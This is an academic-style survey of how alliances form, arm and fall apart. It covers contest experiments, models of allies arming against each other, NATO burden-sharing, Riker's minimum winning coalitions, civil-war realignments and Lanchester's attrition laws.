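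### What allies do in the laboratory

Ke and colleagues first described their experiment in a working paper, *Brothers in Arms* (2010). The experiment involved 240 students in Munich. In most sessions, two allies competed against an outsider for 450 tokens over 12 rounds, with new partners and opponents drawn at random each round. Some winning allies split the prize equally, while others had to fight over it. The table shows average effort in the last six rounds.

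| If the allies win | Allies together: predicted | Allies together: actual | Outsider: predicted | Outsider: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They split the prize | 50 | 148 | 100 | 137 |
| They fight over it | 18 | 134 | 72 | 165 |

The allies did much less free-riding than predicted, and the prospect of a fight had no significant effect on their effort. On these averages, allies who had to fight lost roughly 40 tokens per round, while the outsider gained about 80.

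The allies' solidarity ended once they had defeated their common enemy. Former allies spent 76 per cent of the prize fighting each other, compared with 80 per cent for strangers who had never been allies, a difference that was not significant. In a questionnaire, 38 per cent of the former allies said they had tried to keep effort low for both players' sake, compared with 17 per cent of the strangers, but the former allies spent only slightly less.

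The article published in 2013 reports different results. In its abstract, Ke and colleagues state that former allies fought "even more vigorously" than strangers.

The two versions also differ on effort against the outsider. In the Max Planck Society's account, this effort fell when allies expected to fight each other. It is therefore unclear how much an expected quarrel weakens an alliance whose members cannot avoid it.

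Real allies can usually choose whether to fight each other. *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2015) gave 282 participants this choice. If either ally wanted to fight over the 450 tokens, a fight almost always followed. In the last 12 rounds, 128 of 1,128 contests ended in a fight between the allies. If the allies won about half the contests, they fought after a little under a quarter of their victories.

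Fights were more likely when the peaceful split gave one ally 70 per cent and the other 30. Even the smaller share was worth 135 tokens, while a fight was worth 112.5 in theory and only about 60 given the effort former allies actually made. Allies expected these fights and put less effort into the contest with the outsider. When allies had to announce their intentions in advance, most promised to split the prize, but this made peace no more likely.

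Ke and colleagues also found that allies who had contributed unequally fought each other more often and more fiercely. This suggests that a norm of fairness can harm an alliance as well as help it. The ally who did most of the work may think an equal split is unfair, while an ally who gets less than half may feel cheated.

### Strong players prefer to stand alone

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, let people decide whether to ally. Their 231 participants played 15 rounds in which a computer decided whether two of the three players were allies, and 15 in which those two voted on it, with chance deciding if they disagreed. Winning allies always split the 450 tokens equally.

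Alliances were popular, winning 63 per cent of votes when standing alone carried a fee of 5 tokens and 49 per cent when the alliance carried the fee. In theory a player nets 50 tokens either way, but people who stood alone spent 136 tokens each instead of the predicted 100. This left them with about 14 tokens if the outsider spent as much, while members of alliances formed by the computer netted 47. In practice, then, alliances left players better off because they reduced the very wasteful spending of a three-way fight.

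Members of these alliances spent 52 tokens each, about twice the predicted amount, and won 47 per cent of the time. Members of alliances formed by vote spent 63, perhaps because they felt more loyal to a partner they had chosen. But outsiders also spent more against them, so those members won only 48 per cent of the time and netted 40 tokens.

People who spent more than average when standing alone were less likely to vote for an alliance. Herbst and colleagues explain that weakly motivated players can free-ride on strongly motivated ones, who therefore prefer to stay out. When a reluctant player was paired with a willing one, the reluctant player spent 87 tokens and the willing one 50, for a total of 137. Pairs in which both players had wanted the alliance spent a total of 119. A coalition that relies on volunteers may therefore lack the members who would contribute the most.

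## Defence budgets of allies who also fear one another

Some allies fight each other before they have defeated their common enemy. Dasgupta and Gupta (2024), in *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests*, give the example of Tito's Communist Partisans in Yugoslavia during the Second World War, who fought an internal enemy, the Serbian Chetniks, and an external one, the German army, at the same time. Allies at peace with each other may also keep forces in case the peace ends.

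Economists study defence budgets with guns-versus-butter models, in which each player divides its resources between producing goods and arming to seize or defend them. Hirshleifer's paradox of power comes from such a model. An ally that distrusts its partners can put its resources into production, outward arms against the common enemy, and inward arms against the other allies.

### Two allies and one enemy

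Suppose two allies and one enemy compete for a prize worth 1, with m = 1. Each unit of arms reduces production by one unit, and all three choose their arms at the same time. The alliance's chance of winning is its share of all the arms used in the war. If the alliance wins, each ally's share of the prize is its share of the inward arms.

The allies are equally strong, so each expects half the prize if they win. The war is therefore the same contest as for allies who split the prize peacefully. Together they spend 1/9 against the enemy's 2/9 and win a third of the time. If they split this spending equally, each spends 1/18 on fighting the enemy.

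If the allies' inward arms are x1 and x2, the first ally can expect 1/3 × x1/(x1 + x2) of the prize. It adds inward arms until

1/3 × x2/(x1 + x2)² = 1.

When both allies have the same amount, x, this becomes 1/(12x) = 1, so x is 1/12. Each ally therefore spends 1/18 on arms against the enemy and 1/12 on arms against its partner, so 60 per cent of its arms spending is directed at its partner. Its net payoff is 1/36, or about 0.03.

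Allies who split the prize peacefully net 0.11 each. In this model, rivalry between the allies leaves them poorer but no less likely to win, because they can always buy more arms to use against their common enemy at the same price.

Allies who put off their quarrel until after victory win only a fifth of the time. Allies who arm against each other during the war win more often, but they end up slightly worse off because they spend on the quarrel even if they lose the war.

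### When budgets are fixed

When allies cannot buy more arms, the arms they point at one another reduce their chance of beating the enemy. Suppose each ally has one unit of arms to divide between outward arms, pointed at the enemy, and inward arms, pointed at its fellow allies. If p is the alliance's chance of winning, an ally does best when its outward arms are 1 − p times its inward arms. Each ally therefore points more than half its arms inward, however strong the enemy is.

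| Enemy's arms | Allies' arms that point inward | Allies' chance of winning | Chance if all their arms pointed outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 78% | 95% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 59% | 29% | 50% |
| 10 | 52% | 9% | 17% |

Against an enemy with one unit of arms, the two allies together do worse than either would alone with all its arms aimed at the enemy. As the enemy gets stronger, the allies aim more of their arms at it, but never more than half. The share they aim at each other is the coalition's coordination loss, because it doesn't contribute to the war effort.

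### More allies and milder quarrels

The inward share is smaller when the contest between the allies is less decisive. If a is the decisiveness of that contest, each of two allies competing for a prize of 1 spends a/12 on inward arms, and the inward share is 3a/(3a + 2). The share is 60 per cent at a = 1, 43 per cent at a = ½ and 27 per cent at a = ¼. It also falls to 43 per cent at a = 1 if the allies make a binding agreement to split half the prize equally and contest only the other half.

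If three allies divide the outward burden equally at a = 1, one of them can do better by dropping its outward arms and relying on the other two. The inward share of 73 per cent that the same method would give is therefore not an equilibrium.

A model with production avoids this problem. In Münster (2004), *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, each person divides one unit of time between production, inward arms and outward arms. Their output goes into a common pool. The groups fight over the pool, while the members of each group fight over its share. With n allies, one enemy and a decisiveness of 1 in both contests, the allies' inward arms equal n − 1 times total output, and their outward arms equal half of total output. Inward arms therefore make up (n − 1)/(n − ½) of the allies' total arms, which is 67 per cent for two allies, 80 per cent for three and 95 per cent for ten.

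These shares apply to allies who have agreed on nothing about who gets what. They are too high for most real alliances, because treaties and established borders usually settle most of the division in advance. The allies' relative strength also matters. *Group Contests with Internal Conflict and Power Asymmetry* finds more internal conflict in groups whose members are more evenly matched.

### When an outside threat brings peace inside

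Social scientists have long argued that groups become more cohesive when they face an enemy. Münster found this effect in the model with production. With two allies and one enemy, raising the decisiveness of the outside contest from 1 to 2 cuts the share of resources each ally spends on arms against the other from 50 to 37.5 per cent, and raises the share it spends on arms against the enemy from 25 to 37.5 per cent. More arming also leaves less output to fight over. But when two equal groups compete for a prize of fixed size, the decisiveness of the outside contest has no effect on how much members of a group arm against each other.

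Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, found a much larger difference between the two kinds of model. For two groups of ten, inward arms are 180 times as large as outward arms when the prize is fixed, but slightly smaller than outward arms when people also produce. Hausken (2012), in *On the inappropriateness of collective rent seeking analysis*, argues that the fixed-prize ratio is unrealistically high. This is also a reason for caution about the 60 per cent figure.

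Münster's equations give a ratio of 18 for the same groups in both models. The disagreement seems to come from timing, because Hausken's solution in effect lets people choose their outward arms before their inward arms. If resources are limited, whatever they commit outward cannot be used against their allies, so they commit more outward. With two allies and one enemy, this lowers the inward share from 67 to 50 per cent. But the enemy also arms more, and each ally's income falls by a quarter.

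The effect is more extreme in Münster and Staal (2005), *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*, which uses the difference form of the contest success function. Under this form, when everyone arms equally, the return to one more unit of arms does not fall as the total rises. People therefore put all their arms into whichever contest gives the higher return, so fighting is almost always either internal or external, not both. For two groups of ten, the outside contest has to be at least 1.8 times as decisive as the inside one before the fighting turns outward.

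Münster and Staal also consider groups that decide collectively how much effort to put into the outside conflict before their members choose anything else. These groups put in just enough to stop their members fighting each other, even if they gain almost nothing from the other group. This is a version of the old theory that rulers start wars to keep peace at home, and Münster and Staal report that the statistical evidence for that theory is mixed.

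Their own example from the Spanish Civil War fits the model poorly. The forces on each side joined against a common enemy but also fought among themselves. Clashes between anarchists, Trotskyists and communists in Barcelona in May 1937 killed several hundred people while their side was fighting for survival. The ratio form describes this better because it allows both kinds of fighting at once.

A group may also try to settle its internal conflict before it faces the enemy. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek ordered the local general not to resist and concentrated on fighting the Communists. Dasgupta and Gupta show that this can benefit the rivals if the outside war can wait. With two rivals, the winner of the internal fight then has an even chance against the enemy, and each rival nets 0.06 on average, about twice as much as by fighting both contests at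 once. However, they assume that the civil war doesn't weaken the winner. Chiang had not defeated the Communists by 1937, when the two sides agreed to a truce to fight Japan.

### Who pays for the common defence

Allies who trust each other still have to divide the cost of defence. In 1966 Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser published an economic theory of alliances that treats security as a public good. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) summarises its two main conclusions, which are that the alliance as a whole spends too little and that its large members bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

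Suppose two countries have incomes of 90 and 10, and each would spend a tenth of its income on defence if it stood alone. In an alliance, the large country's 9 units protect both. The small country would have bought only 1 unit for itself, so it has no reason to buy any and spends nothing, while the large country still spends 10 per cent of its income. If both had incomes of 50 and the same preferences, each would spend about 5 per cent in a standard model of this choice.

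NATO is the usual test of the theory. The United States had 52 per cent of the allies' combined GDP in 2025 but 60 per cent of their defence spending, according to Airforce Technology (2026). As a share of GDP, it spent nearly 40 per cent more than the other members combined. This agrees with the theory, although the United States also pays for forces in Asia and elsewhere that contribute little to Europe's defence.

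Among NATO members other than the United States, the size of a country's economy is a poor predictor of the share of GDP it spends on defence. The German broadcaster DW reports that Poland, the three Baltic states, Denmark and Norway all spent a larger share in 2025 than the United States, which spent 3.19 per cent. Germany, with a much larger economy than any of them, spent 2.39 per cent. The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) finds that the countries closest to Russia have raised their spending fastest. A likely explanation is that defence is only partly a public good for the alliance. Estonian troops, for example, protect Estonia first, and the Estonian government cannot be sure that allied troops will arrive in time.

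In June 2025 the NATO allies promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. NATO's annual report divides this into 3.5 per cent for core defence and 1.5 per cent for related investments, such as infrastructure and civil preparedness. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) shows five members on course to reach 3.5 per cent for core defence in 2026, and 17 on course to reach 1.5 per cent for related investments. *Rapport* (2026), by the Norwegian news agency NTB, lists the five countries on course to meet the whole target in 2026 as Poland, Greece and the Baltic states. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts that the largest economies will spend the largest shares of GDP, but the United States, Britain, France and Germany were all still below 3.5 per cent.

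European members and Canada also account for a growing share of the alliance's defence spending. NTB reports that they were expected to spend $634 billion in 2026, 11 per cent more than the year before, compared with $850 billion for the United States. The defence analysts at Janes, who count spending differently, put their share at 32 per cent in 2022 and 41 per cent in 2026. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, projects that they could outspend the United States by the end of the decade if the trend continues.

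Free-riding has therefore decreased, but the cause is unclear from the figures. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made defence more valuable to nearby countries, while criticism from the United States, the largest member, made American protection less certain. The pledge may have helped by giving every member the same target relative to its income. But it relies on political pressure, and CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) describes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, scolding members that had no credible plan to meet the target.

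Budget totals also don't show whom a country is arming against. Greece is one of NATO's highest spenders relative to income, and it has long-running disputes with Turkey, another member. Some of what NATO counts as a contribution to the common defence may therefore be a precaution against an ally.

### Arms that work in both directions

The calculations so far treat inward and outward arms as separate, but a country can use the same tank against an enemy or a former ally. Hausken acknowledges that the model would need changes to cover such weapons.

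Suppose every weapon counts fully both in the war against the enemy and in the later contest between the allies. With two allies, one enemy and a prize of 1, an ally's expected share is its own arms divided by everyone's arms, just as if all three stood alone. Each ally spends 2/9 and nets 0.11, and the alliance wins two thirds of the time. When the allies need separate arms for each contest, the alliance wins only a third of the time and each ally nets 0.03. Rivalry strengthens the alliance here because the arms an ally buys to use against its partner also help the alliance win the war.

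This result depends on weapons surviving the war. An ally that sends its tanks to the front may lose them, while a partner that keeps its tanks in reserve will still have them when the fighting ends, so each has a reason to let the other fight.

Specialised forces could reduce the fear that leads allies to arm against one another. Submarines may be useful against a naval enemy while posing little threat to a landlocked ally. One ally could also supply aircraft and another artillery, which would make it harder for either to attack the other alone. But the coalition would then depend on every member contributing its forces, as in a weakest-link contest.

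Allies could instead agree to limit their inward arms and allow inspections. In the original example, halving these arms would lower the inward share from 60 to 43 per cent and raise each ally's net payoff from 0.03 to 0.07, without reducing the alliance's chance of winning. However, a lower limit makes cheating more tempting. At the original level, the last unit of inward arms is worth just what it costs. If both allies cut to a quarter of that level, the first hidden weapons return about four times their cost, so a stricter agreement needs inspectors who can find smaller violations.

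## Why coalitions stop short of including everyone

Rivalry inside an alliance also gives its members a reason to keep some possible partners out. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that when the winners take a fixed prize from the losers, players form coalitions just large enough to win, known as minimum winning coalitions. This argument is called the size principle.

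Suppose three landowners have 60 acres each, and any two can seize the land of the third. Two who ally gain 30 acres each. If all three ally, there is nobody to take land from, so they gain nothing. Among five such landowners, a coalition of three is enough to win, and it takes 120 acres, or 40 per member. A fourth member would leave only 60 acres to take, or 15 each, so the three would turn the fourth away.

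Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, sets out Riker's assumptions that one player's gain is another's loss, that players are rational and fully informed, and that they can pay each other to join a coalition. These payments make it hard to predict which coalition will form. If A and B plan to seize C's land, C can offer A 40 of B's 60 acres to change sides. But B can then offer C an equal split of A's land, which gives C more than the 20 acres it would get from its deal with A. A partner who demands more than half therefore risks exclusion.

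Riker's proof was weak. Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory, advised a publisher to reject Riker's book. Frohlich, in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, and Hardin, in *Hollow Victory*, concluded that Riker's principle holds only for a restricted class of games. Shepsle, in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, replied to another critic, whose analysis had an important omission.

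Riker also looked for evidence in history. After the War of 1812, the American Federalist party virtually disappeared, leaving nearly everyone in one party. Riker interpreted some of Andrew Jackson's quarrels as president as an effort to drive members out of a coalition too large to reward them. This test is lenient because Riker concentrated on cases in which oversized coalitions had shrunk, as his theory predicts.

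### When a larger coalition makes sense

Riker relaxed the assumption of full information. In one of his examples, a coalition needs 51 of 101 players to win, and two blocs of 48 compete for five uncommitted players. Each bloc needs three of the five but cannot be sure who will accept, so it may make offers to four or all five. Riker concluded that coalitions grow larger as information gets worse.

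Doubts about loyalty have the same effect. If each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of turning up, a coalition of 51 gets the 51 votes it needs only 7 per cent of the time. A coalition of 57 gets them 98 per cent of the time, and the six extra members reduce each share of the spoils by only about a tenth.

A common threat can remove the reason for exclusion altogether. Suppose each member of a coalition of n brings one unit of strength, the enemy has s units, and the coalition's chance of winning is its share of the total. If the members win, they split spoils worth 1 equally. If they lose, each suffers a loss of L. Each member can then expect

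n/(n + s) × 1/n − s/(n + s) × L = (1 − sL)/(n + s).

If sL is less than 1, this amount is positive and shrinks as n grows, so the members want no recruits. If sL is greater than 1, it is negative and rises toward zero as n grows, so they welcome everyone. For example, members facing an enemy as strong as ten of them will welcome everyone if each would lose the equivalent of more than a tenth of the total spoils in a defeat. Outsiders who might otherwise join the enemy are worth including even when the threat is smaller.

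A public prize works in a similar way, because recruits add strength without taking anything from the other members. But in a very decisive contest, a coalition that is already well ahead gains little from more members, so it may still exclude people if there are any spoils to divide.

### Governments with more parties than they need

Improta (2023) found that minimum winning coalitions had been no more frequent in Western Europe than oversized ones, which include parties that the majority does not need, even though parliaments seem like a good place to find minimum winning coalitions, since everyone can count the seats. Tuttnauer reports in *Supersize me* that oversized governments have been almost as common as minimum winning ones across the democratic world, and are the norm in Finland, Switzerland and Israel.

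Volden and Carrubba (2004) tested five explanations for oversized governments on data from 24 countries between 1955 and 1998. The evidence favoured the theory that these governments form when bargains between the parties are harder to maintain. A government with spare seats can survive if one party breaks a deal. If this is the reason, wartime coalitions should have at least as much use for spare members, because no court or parliament enforces their agreements.

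### Coalitions that must survive the next purge

A coalition's members may also worry that some of them will later form a smaller coalition and remove the rest. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each player has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half the total can eliminate everyone else. The survivors can then do the same to each other, and they cannot make binding promises not to. Players want to survive and, if they do, to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

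Suppose three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to join, and all three stay together. Their coalition is self-enforcing because every smaller group strong enough to take it over would itself be unstable.

If a fourth player with a power of 10 enters, the original three hold 12 of the total 22, so they can remove the newcomer and still be safe from each other. The newcomer can't prevent this by recruiting two of them first. Even with the two strongest, it would hold more than half of the coalition's total power of 19 and could remove its partners next, so nobody joins it.

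A weak newcomer can be just as disruptive. If the fourth player has a power of 2, the players with 2, 3 and 4 together have 9 out of 14. They can remove the player with 5, the strongest of the original three, who was safe before the newcomer arrived. The same fear as before then holds the remaining three together.

When all players have nearly equal power, self-enforcing coalitions have 1, 3, 7, 15 members, and so on. A coalition of four is not safe, because three members can remove the fourth and then stay together. A coalition of seven is safe because any majority that removed the others would have four to six members and would face a further purge. A coalition of everyone can therefore survive at one size but collapse when a single member joins or leaves.

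These results depend on the stronger side always winning. In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998), the players' strengths are fixed, and a contest success function gives each side's probability of winning. Two of three players ally against the third only if combining their strength gives them a better chance of winning than the sum of their separate chances. In the ratio form, this means that the exponent on strength, m, is greater than 1. The two weaker players tend to ally against the strongest.

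Bloch describes an extension to four players by Guofu Tan and Ruqu Wang. If the strongest player is stronger than the two weakest combined, the other three ally against it. If they win, the two weakest ally against the third. With m = 2 and the same powers as before, the chances of being the last one left are:

| Power | Everyone fights separately | Successive alliances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 41% |
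| 5 | 17% | 20% |
| 4 | 11% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 14% |

Here the player with strength 3 is willing to help remove the player with strength 5, because it would still have a 36 per cent chance of winning the final fight against the player with strength 4. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, it would be certain to lose that fight. Players' fear of being purged next is therefore better at holding a coalition together when the stronger side is more likely to win a fight.

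### Peace among everyone

Game theorists call a coalition of all the players the grand coalition. In most contest models it has no opponent, so its members share the prize and spend nothing on fighting. But each may be tempted to leave and try to win everything.

The table applies Bloch's formulas to ten people with linear costs. Payoffs are percentages of the prize's value to someone who wins it alone.

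| Prize | Each of ten at peace | Deserter, if the other nine stay together | Each of the nine | Each, if everyone fights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 100 | 25 | 47 | 1 |
| Private, split equally | 10 | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| Private, fought over by the winners | 1 | 98 | 0.01 | 1 |

Nobody wants to leave a coalition of ten if the prize is public, but if it is private, a deserter does extremely well because the other nine each expect only a small share and so make little effort. For all ten to stay, each would need to enjoy about 46 per cent of what a lone winner would, so the prize has to be largely public.

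Whether desertion pays off also depends on how the others respond. If they split up too, the deserter ends up with 1 per cent and would have done at least as well by staying. Sánchez-Pagés (2007), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, found that, with private prizes, only a fight of all against all is stable if the rest stay together after a desertion. If the group breaks up after any desertion, larger coalitions, including the grand coalition, can also be stable, provided that rivalry over the prize is not too strong.

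If the remaining nine would split a private prize equally, they have no strong reason to prefer staying together or splitting up, since each nets 1 per cent either way. If they would fight over the prize, they do better by splitting up. Strong rivalry can therefore deter desertion, while weaker rivalry can encourage it because the first person to leave can expect the others to stay together.

Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, found that several competing alliances can be stable even when the winners will fight each other over the spoils and alliances have no technical advantage. Free-riding helps make them stable, because people who contribute less to their alliance also waste less on the contest.

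In a group of twelve, for instance, each person nets 0.7 per cent of the prize if everyone fights alone. Each nets 2.4 per cent if they form six pairs, and 1.3 per cent if they form two alliances of six. If all twelve form a grand coalition and then fight each other over the prize, each nets 0.7 per cent again. Many small alliances are therefore better for everyone than a few large ones.

These pairs are stable only if people look ahead. Two partners who separated would each net 25 per cent if nobody else reacted, because the other pairs would stop competing against them, so someone who cared only about the next fight would leave. Garfinkel's players stay because they expect others to desert as well, until everyone is alone and nets 0.7 per cent.

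### Shifting alliances in Afghanistan and Bosnia

The political scientist Fotini Christia applied a version of Riker's argument to wars with three or more sides in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012). She argues that armed groups want to be on the winning side but also want a large share of the spoils, which they cannot trust a much stronger partner to give them. They therefore choose allies according to relative power, then justify the choice by appealing to a common religion, ethnicity or history. She studied wars in Afghanistan and Bosnia closely and tested the argument on 53 civil wars.

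In 1992 the Uzbek commander Abdul Rashid Dostum sided with the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud in Afghanistan. In 1994 Dostum joined Massoud's Pashtun rival, Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, in attacking Massoud's side. Dostum and Massoud allied again after the Taliban captured Kabul in 1996. In Bosnia, Croats and Bosniaks fought together against the Serbs in 1992, against each other in 1993, and together again from 1994. Ethnic loyalty explains these reversals poorly, because the groups' identities did not change.

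Relative power may not explain every change of alliance. The United States brokered the Croat–Bosniak agreement of 1994, so outside pressure also played a part. Power is also hard to measure during a war, so after an alliance changes, it is easy to find a shift in power that seems to explain it. Riker's principle has a similar weakness, because one can always blame an oversized coalition on poor information.

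Other researchers have found different motives. *Networks of Cooperation* (Gade, Gabbay, Hafez and Kelly, 2019) found that similar ideology was a primary driver of cooperation among Syrian rebel groups. This counts against a theory based on power alone, although a joint operation requires less trust than a lasting alliance. Lee Seymour's *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars* (2014) attributes realignments in Sudan to local rivalries and patronage, which suggests that a government can sometimes buy its opponents' support.

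### Buying off part of a broad coalition

Suppose ten coalition members have one unit of strength each and face a unified outsider with ten. The coalition has an even chance of winning and would split the prize equally, so each member can expect 5 per cent of the prize. The outsider has to offer slightly more than that to win one member over. The table shows what the outsider would gain, before paying, as a percentage of the prize.

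| Decisiveness | Member stands aside | Member changes sides |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| m = 2 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| m = 4 | 10.4 | 19.1 |

At m = 1, the outsider never gains by buying off a member. If the member stands aside, much of the benefit goes to the remaining nine, who share with one fewer partner. At m = 2, paying a member 5 per cent to change sides brings the outsider almost twice that amount. The outsider could also promise to pay only if it wins, as the blocs do in Riker's example, but it would then have to offer about 8 per cent.

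The rest of the coalition could match any offer that is worth making. At m = 2, keeping the wavering member is worth up to 9.9 per cent of the prize to the other nine, which is also the most the outsider could offer. But each of the nine would prefer the others to give up the necessary share, while the outsider can raise its offer without anyone's agreement.

If the members are fighting for survival, the outsider may not need to pay them to stand aside. At m = 1, each member has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, so a believable promise of safety is very valuable. If five members accept and stand aside, the outsider's chance of winning rises to 67 per cent, and the remaining five have even more reason to accept.

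The promise is hard to believe, though, if the outsider will be strong enough to break it. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the player with a power of 10 has this problem when it tries to recruit the players with 4 and 5. If it could transfer slightly more than half a unit of power to them, the new coalition would be safe, because the strong player would no longer hold more than half of the total. But the recruits would still have larger shares of power if they stayed with the player who has 3. To match those shares, the strong player would have to give up 5.25 of its 10 units, and the recruits could then keep the extra power and return to their old ally.

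## Attrition models and the cost of fighting separately

An enemy that cannot buy off part of a coalition may still fight its members one at a time. Attrition models can show how much this weakens the coalition because they carry losses from one battle into the next. Lanchester (1916) derived two laws of attrition in *Aircraft in Warfare*. Fighting separately puts the coalition at a large disadvantage under the square law but at none under the linear law.

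### The square law and the linear law

Suppose a Blue army of B soldiers and a Red army of R soldiers fight with rifles in the open. All of them can see the enemy, and they choose a new target as soon as the last one falls. Each army then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Here b is the number of Red soldiers that one Blue soldier puts out of action per unit of time, and r is the reverse. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

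bB dB = rR dR.

Integrating both sides shows that bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. If this difference is positive at the start, Blue wins, because B cannot reach zero without making it negative. An army's fighting strength is therefore its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number.

Numbers matter more than weapon quality because an extra soldier adds to the army's fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over one more target, while a better weapon only adds to the fire. In Lanchester's example, one machine-gunner does as much damage as 16 riflemen, but replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 machine-gunners, even though 63 would match their firepower. Each of the 250 gunners draws the fire that would have been spread over four riflemen, so he lasts a quarter as long and does the work of only four riflemen.

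The linear law describes fighting in which an army cannot concentrate its fire. In hand-to-hand combat along a line, most soldiers face one opponent at a time, and any extra soldiers have to wait behind them. The law also applies when gunners fire blindly into an area that they know the enemy occupies. The number of hits then depends on how many guns are firing and on how many soldiers are in the area:

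dB/dt = −rRB

dR/dt = −bBR

Dividing these equations gives b dB = r dR, so bB − rR stays constant, and numbers and quality now count equally. A larger army still has more guns, but it also has more soldiers in the path of the shells, which cancels one of its two advantages.

Which of two armies wins can therefore depend on the range at which they fight. Lanchester imagines 100 machine-gunners against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, with both sides firing into an area, the gunners are worth 1,600 riflemen, or 16 each, and win. If the riflemen rush forward until they can aim at individuals, they win even if half of them fall on the way, because 600² is more than twice 16 × 100².

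### The square-root rule

In another of Lanchester's examples, an army of 50,000 fights armies of 40,000 and 30,000, all with equally good soldiers. If it fights the army of 40,000 first, it wins with 30,000 soldiers left, because 50² − 40² = 30². It then faces the second army on equal terms. If the two smaller armies combine before fighting, their 70,000 soldiers have nearly twice the fighting strength of the 50,000. They destroy the opposing army and have about 49,000 soldiers left.

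Each battle reduces the square of the attacker's numbers by the square of the defeated army's numbers. To match n equal armies in turn, an attacker therefore needs only √n times as many soldiers as one of them. An attacker with 20,000 soldiers can match four armies of 10,000 fought one at a time, and an attacker with 100,000 can match a hundred such armies, which total a million soldiers.

A group that free-rides over a public prize with quadratic costs also has an effective size of √n, so its coordination loss is the same. Free-riding and fighting separately are different causes of loss, so a coalition can suffer both. Suppose each of a hundred allies sends only a tenth of its army because it relies on the others. The contingents would be as strong as ten full armies if they fought together, but only as strong as one if the enemy met them one at a time.

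Lanchester argued that, in the limit, reinforcements arriving in an endless stream of tiny groups have zero fighting value, however many come in total. He added that this is true only in the open, since a small force that has dug in can still do a lot of damage.

Fighting in several places weakens a coalition when the enemy can bring its whole force against each part. MacKay points out that if both sides divide in the same way and fight identical battles at the same time, the result is the same as in one large battle. By the square-root rule, a fleet split into two equal squadrons needs about 40 per cent more ships to be as safe as a united one. Lanchester warned that even this might not be enough, because an enemy that had beaten the first squadron could go home for repairs before facing the second.

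Under the linear law, the army of 50,000 beats the army of 40,000 with 10,000 soldiers left, then loses to the army of 30,000, which has 20,000 left. The armies of 40,000 and 30,000 would also have 20,000 soldiers left if they fought together.

### When every side can fight every other

Allies can attack before the enemy reaches them. *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War* (Kress, Lin and MacKay, 2018) extends the square law to any number of sides, each free to divide its fire among the others. In the paper, a side is dominant if it can defeat all the others combined. If all soldiers are equally effective, a side is dominant when it has more than half of them.

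For soldiers of unequal quality, let xi be the size of side i, and let θij be the rate at which one of its soldiers puts soldiers of side j out of action. Side 1 is dominant if

x1² > Σ (θi1/θ1i) xi² + 2 Σ (θi1/θ1j) xi xj.

The first sum covers side 1's opponents and gives what side 1 would need to beat them one after another. The second covers pairs of opponents, where j is the one side 1 destroys first. It measures what the opponents gain by fighting at the same time, since i keeps shooting while side 1 fights j.

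Lin and MacKay proved in 2014 that a side facing several opponents should direct all its fire at one of them until it is gone, then move on to the next. *Lanchester models of mixed & multilateral fights* (MacKay 2018) gives the rule for choosing the order. For each opponent, the side multiplies the rate at which that opponent's soldiers kill its own by the rate at which its own soldiers kill theirs, and it starts with the opponent that has the highest product. The first target is an opponent that is dangerous, easy to kill, or both.

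Suppose side 1 faces two groups of ten soldiers that are equally easy to kill, but one group kills twice as fast as the other. Side 1's soldiers are as effective as the slower group's. To defeat both groups, side 1 needs a strength of 22.4 if it destroys the more dangerous group first and 26.5 if it destroys the other first. It would need only 17.3 if it could fight the groups separately.

This rule could make allies reluctant to fight, because the ally the enemy targets first may expect to be destroyed before the coalition wins. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) also notes that in a model with discrete time steps, a very small army can be wiped out even though its allies win the war.

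Kress and colleagues find that if no side is dominant, all sides move toward mutual annihilation. If one side has 40 soldiers and three others have 20 each, the largest could beat the others one at a time, since 40² is greater than 3 × 20². But when it comes close to dominance, the others all fire on it, even without a treaty. The same happens to any other side that gets too far ahead, so all of them shrink together. Division therefore doesn't let the strongest side win here, provided the others react in time.

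Two sides could agree to eliminate a third and then fight each other. The third side's best reply would be to aim its remaining fire so that the other two are exactly matched when it is eliminated and then destroy each other. Kress and colleagues think such precision is impossible in practice and expect all sides to avoid letting any side come near dominance. Their main result also holds under the linear law.

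This result depends on what the sides want. In the model, a side that cannot win would rather see everyone destroyed than leave a winner. If each side cares only about reducing its own casualties, the weakest often does well because it threatens the others least. MacKay gives the example of three gunmen who hit with probabilities of 80, 60 and 40 per cent. Who shoots next is random, and each aims at the better shot of his two opponents. The best shot survives 30 per cent of the time and the worst 37 per cent.

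The sides must also be able to change targets. Kress, Caulkins and colleagues (2017) assume in *Lanchester Model for Three-Way Combat* that each of three sides divides its fire in fixed proportions until one of them is eliminated. One side then usually wins, and a side that cannot win may still determine which of the others does. This model probably better describes a coalition whose members are slow to recognise the main threat.

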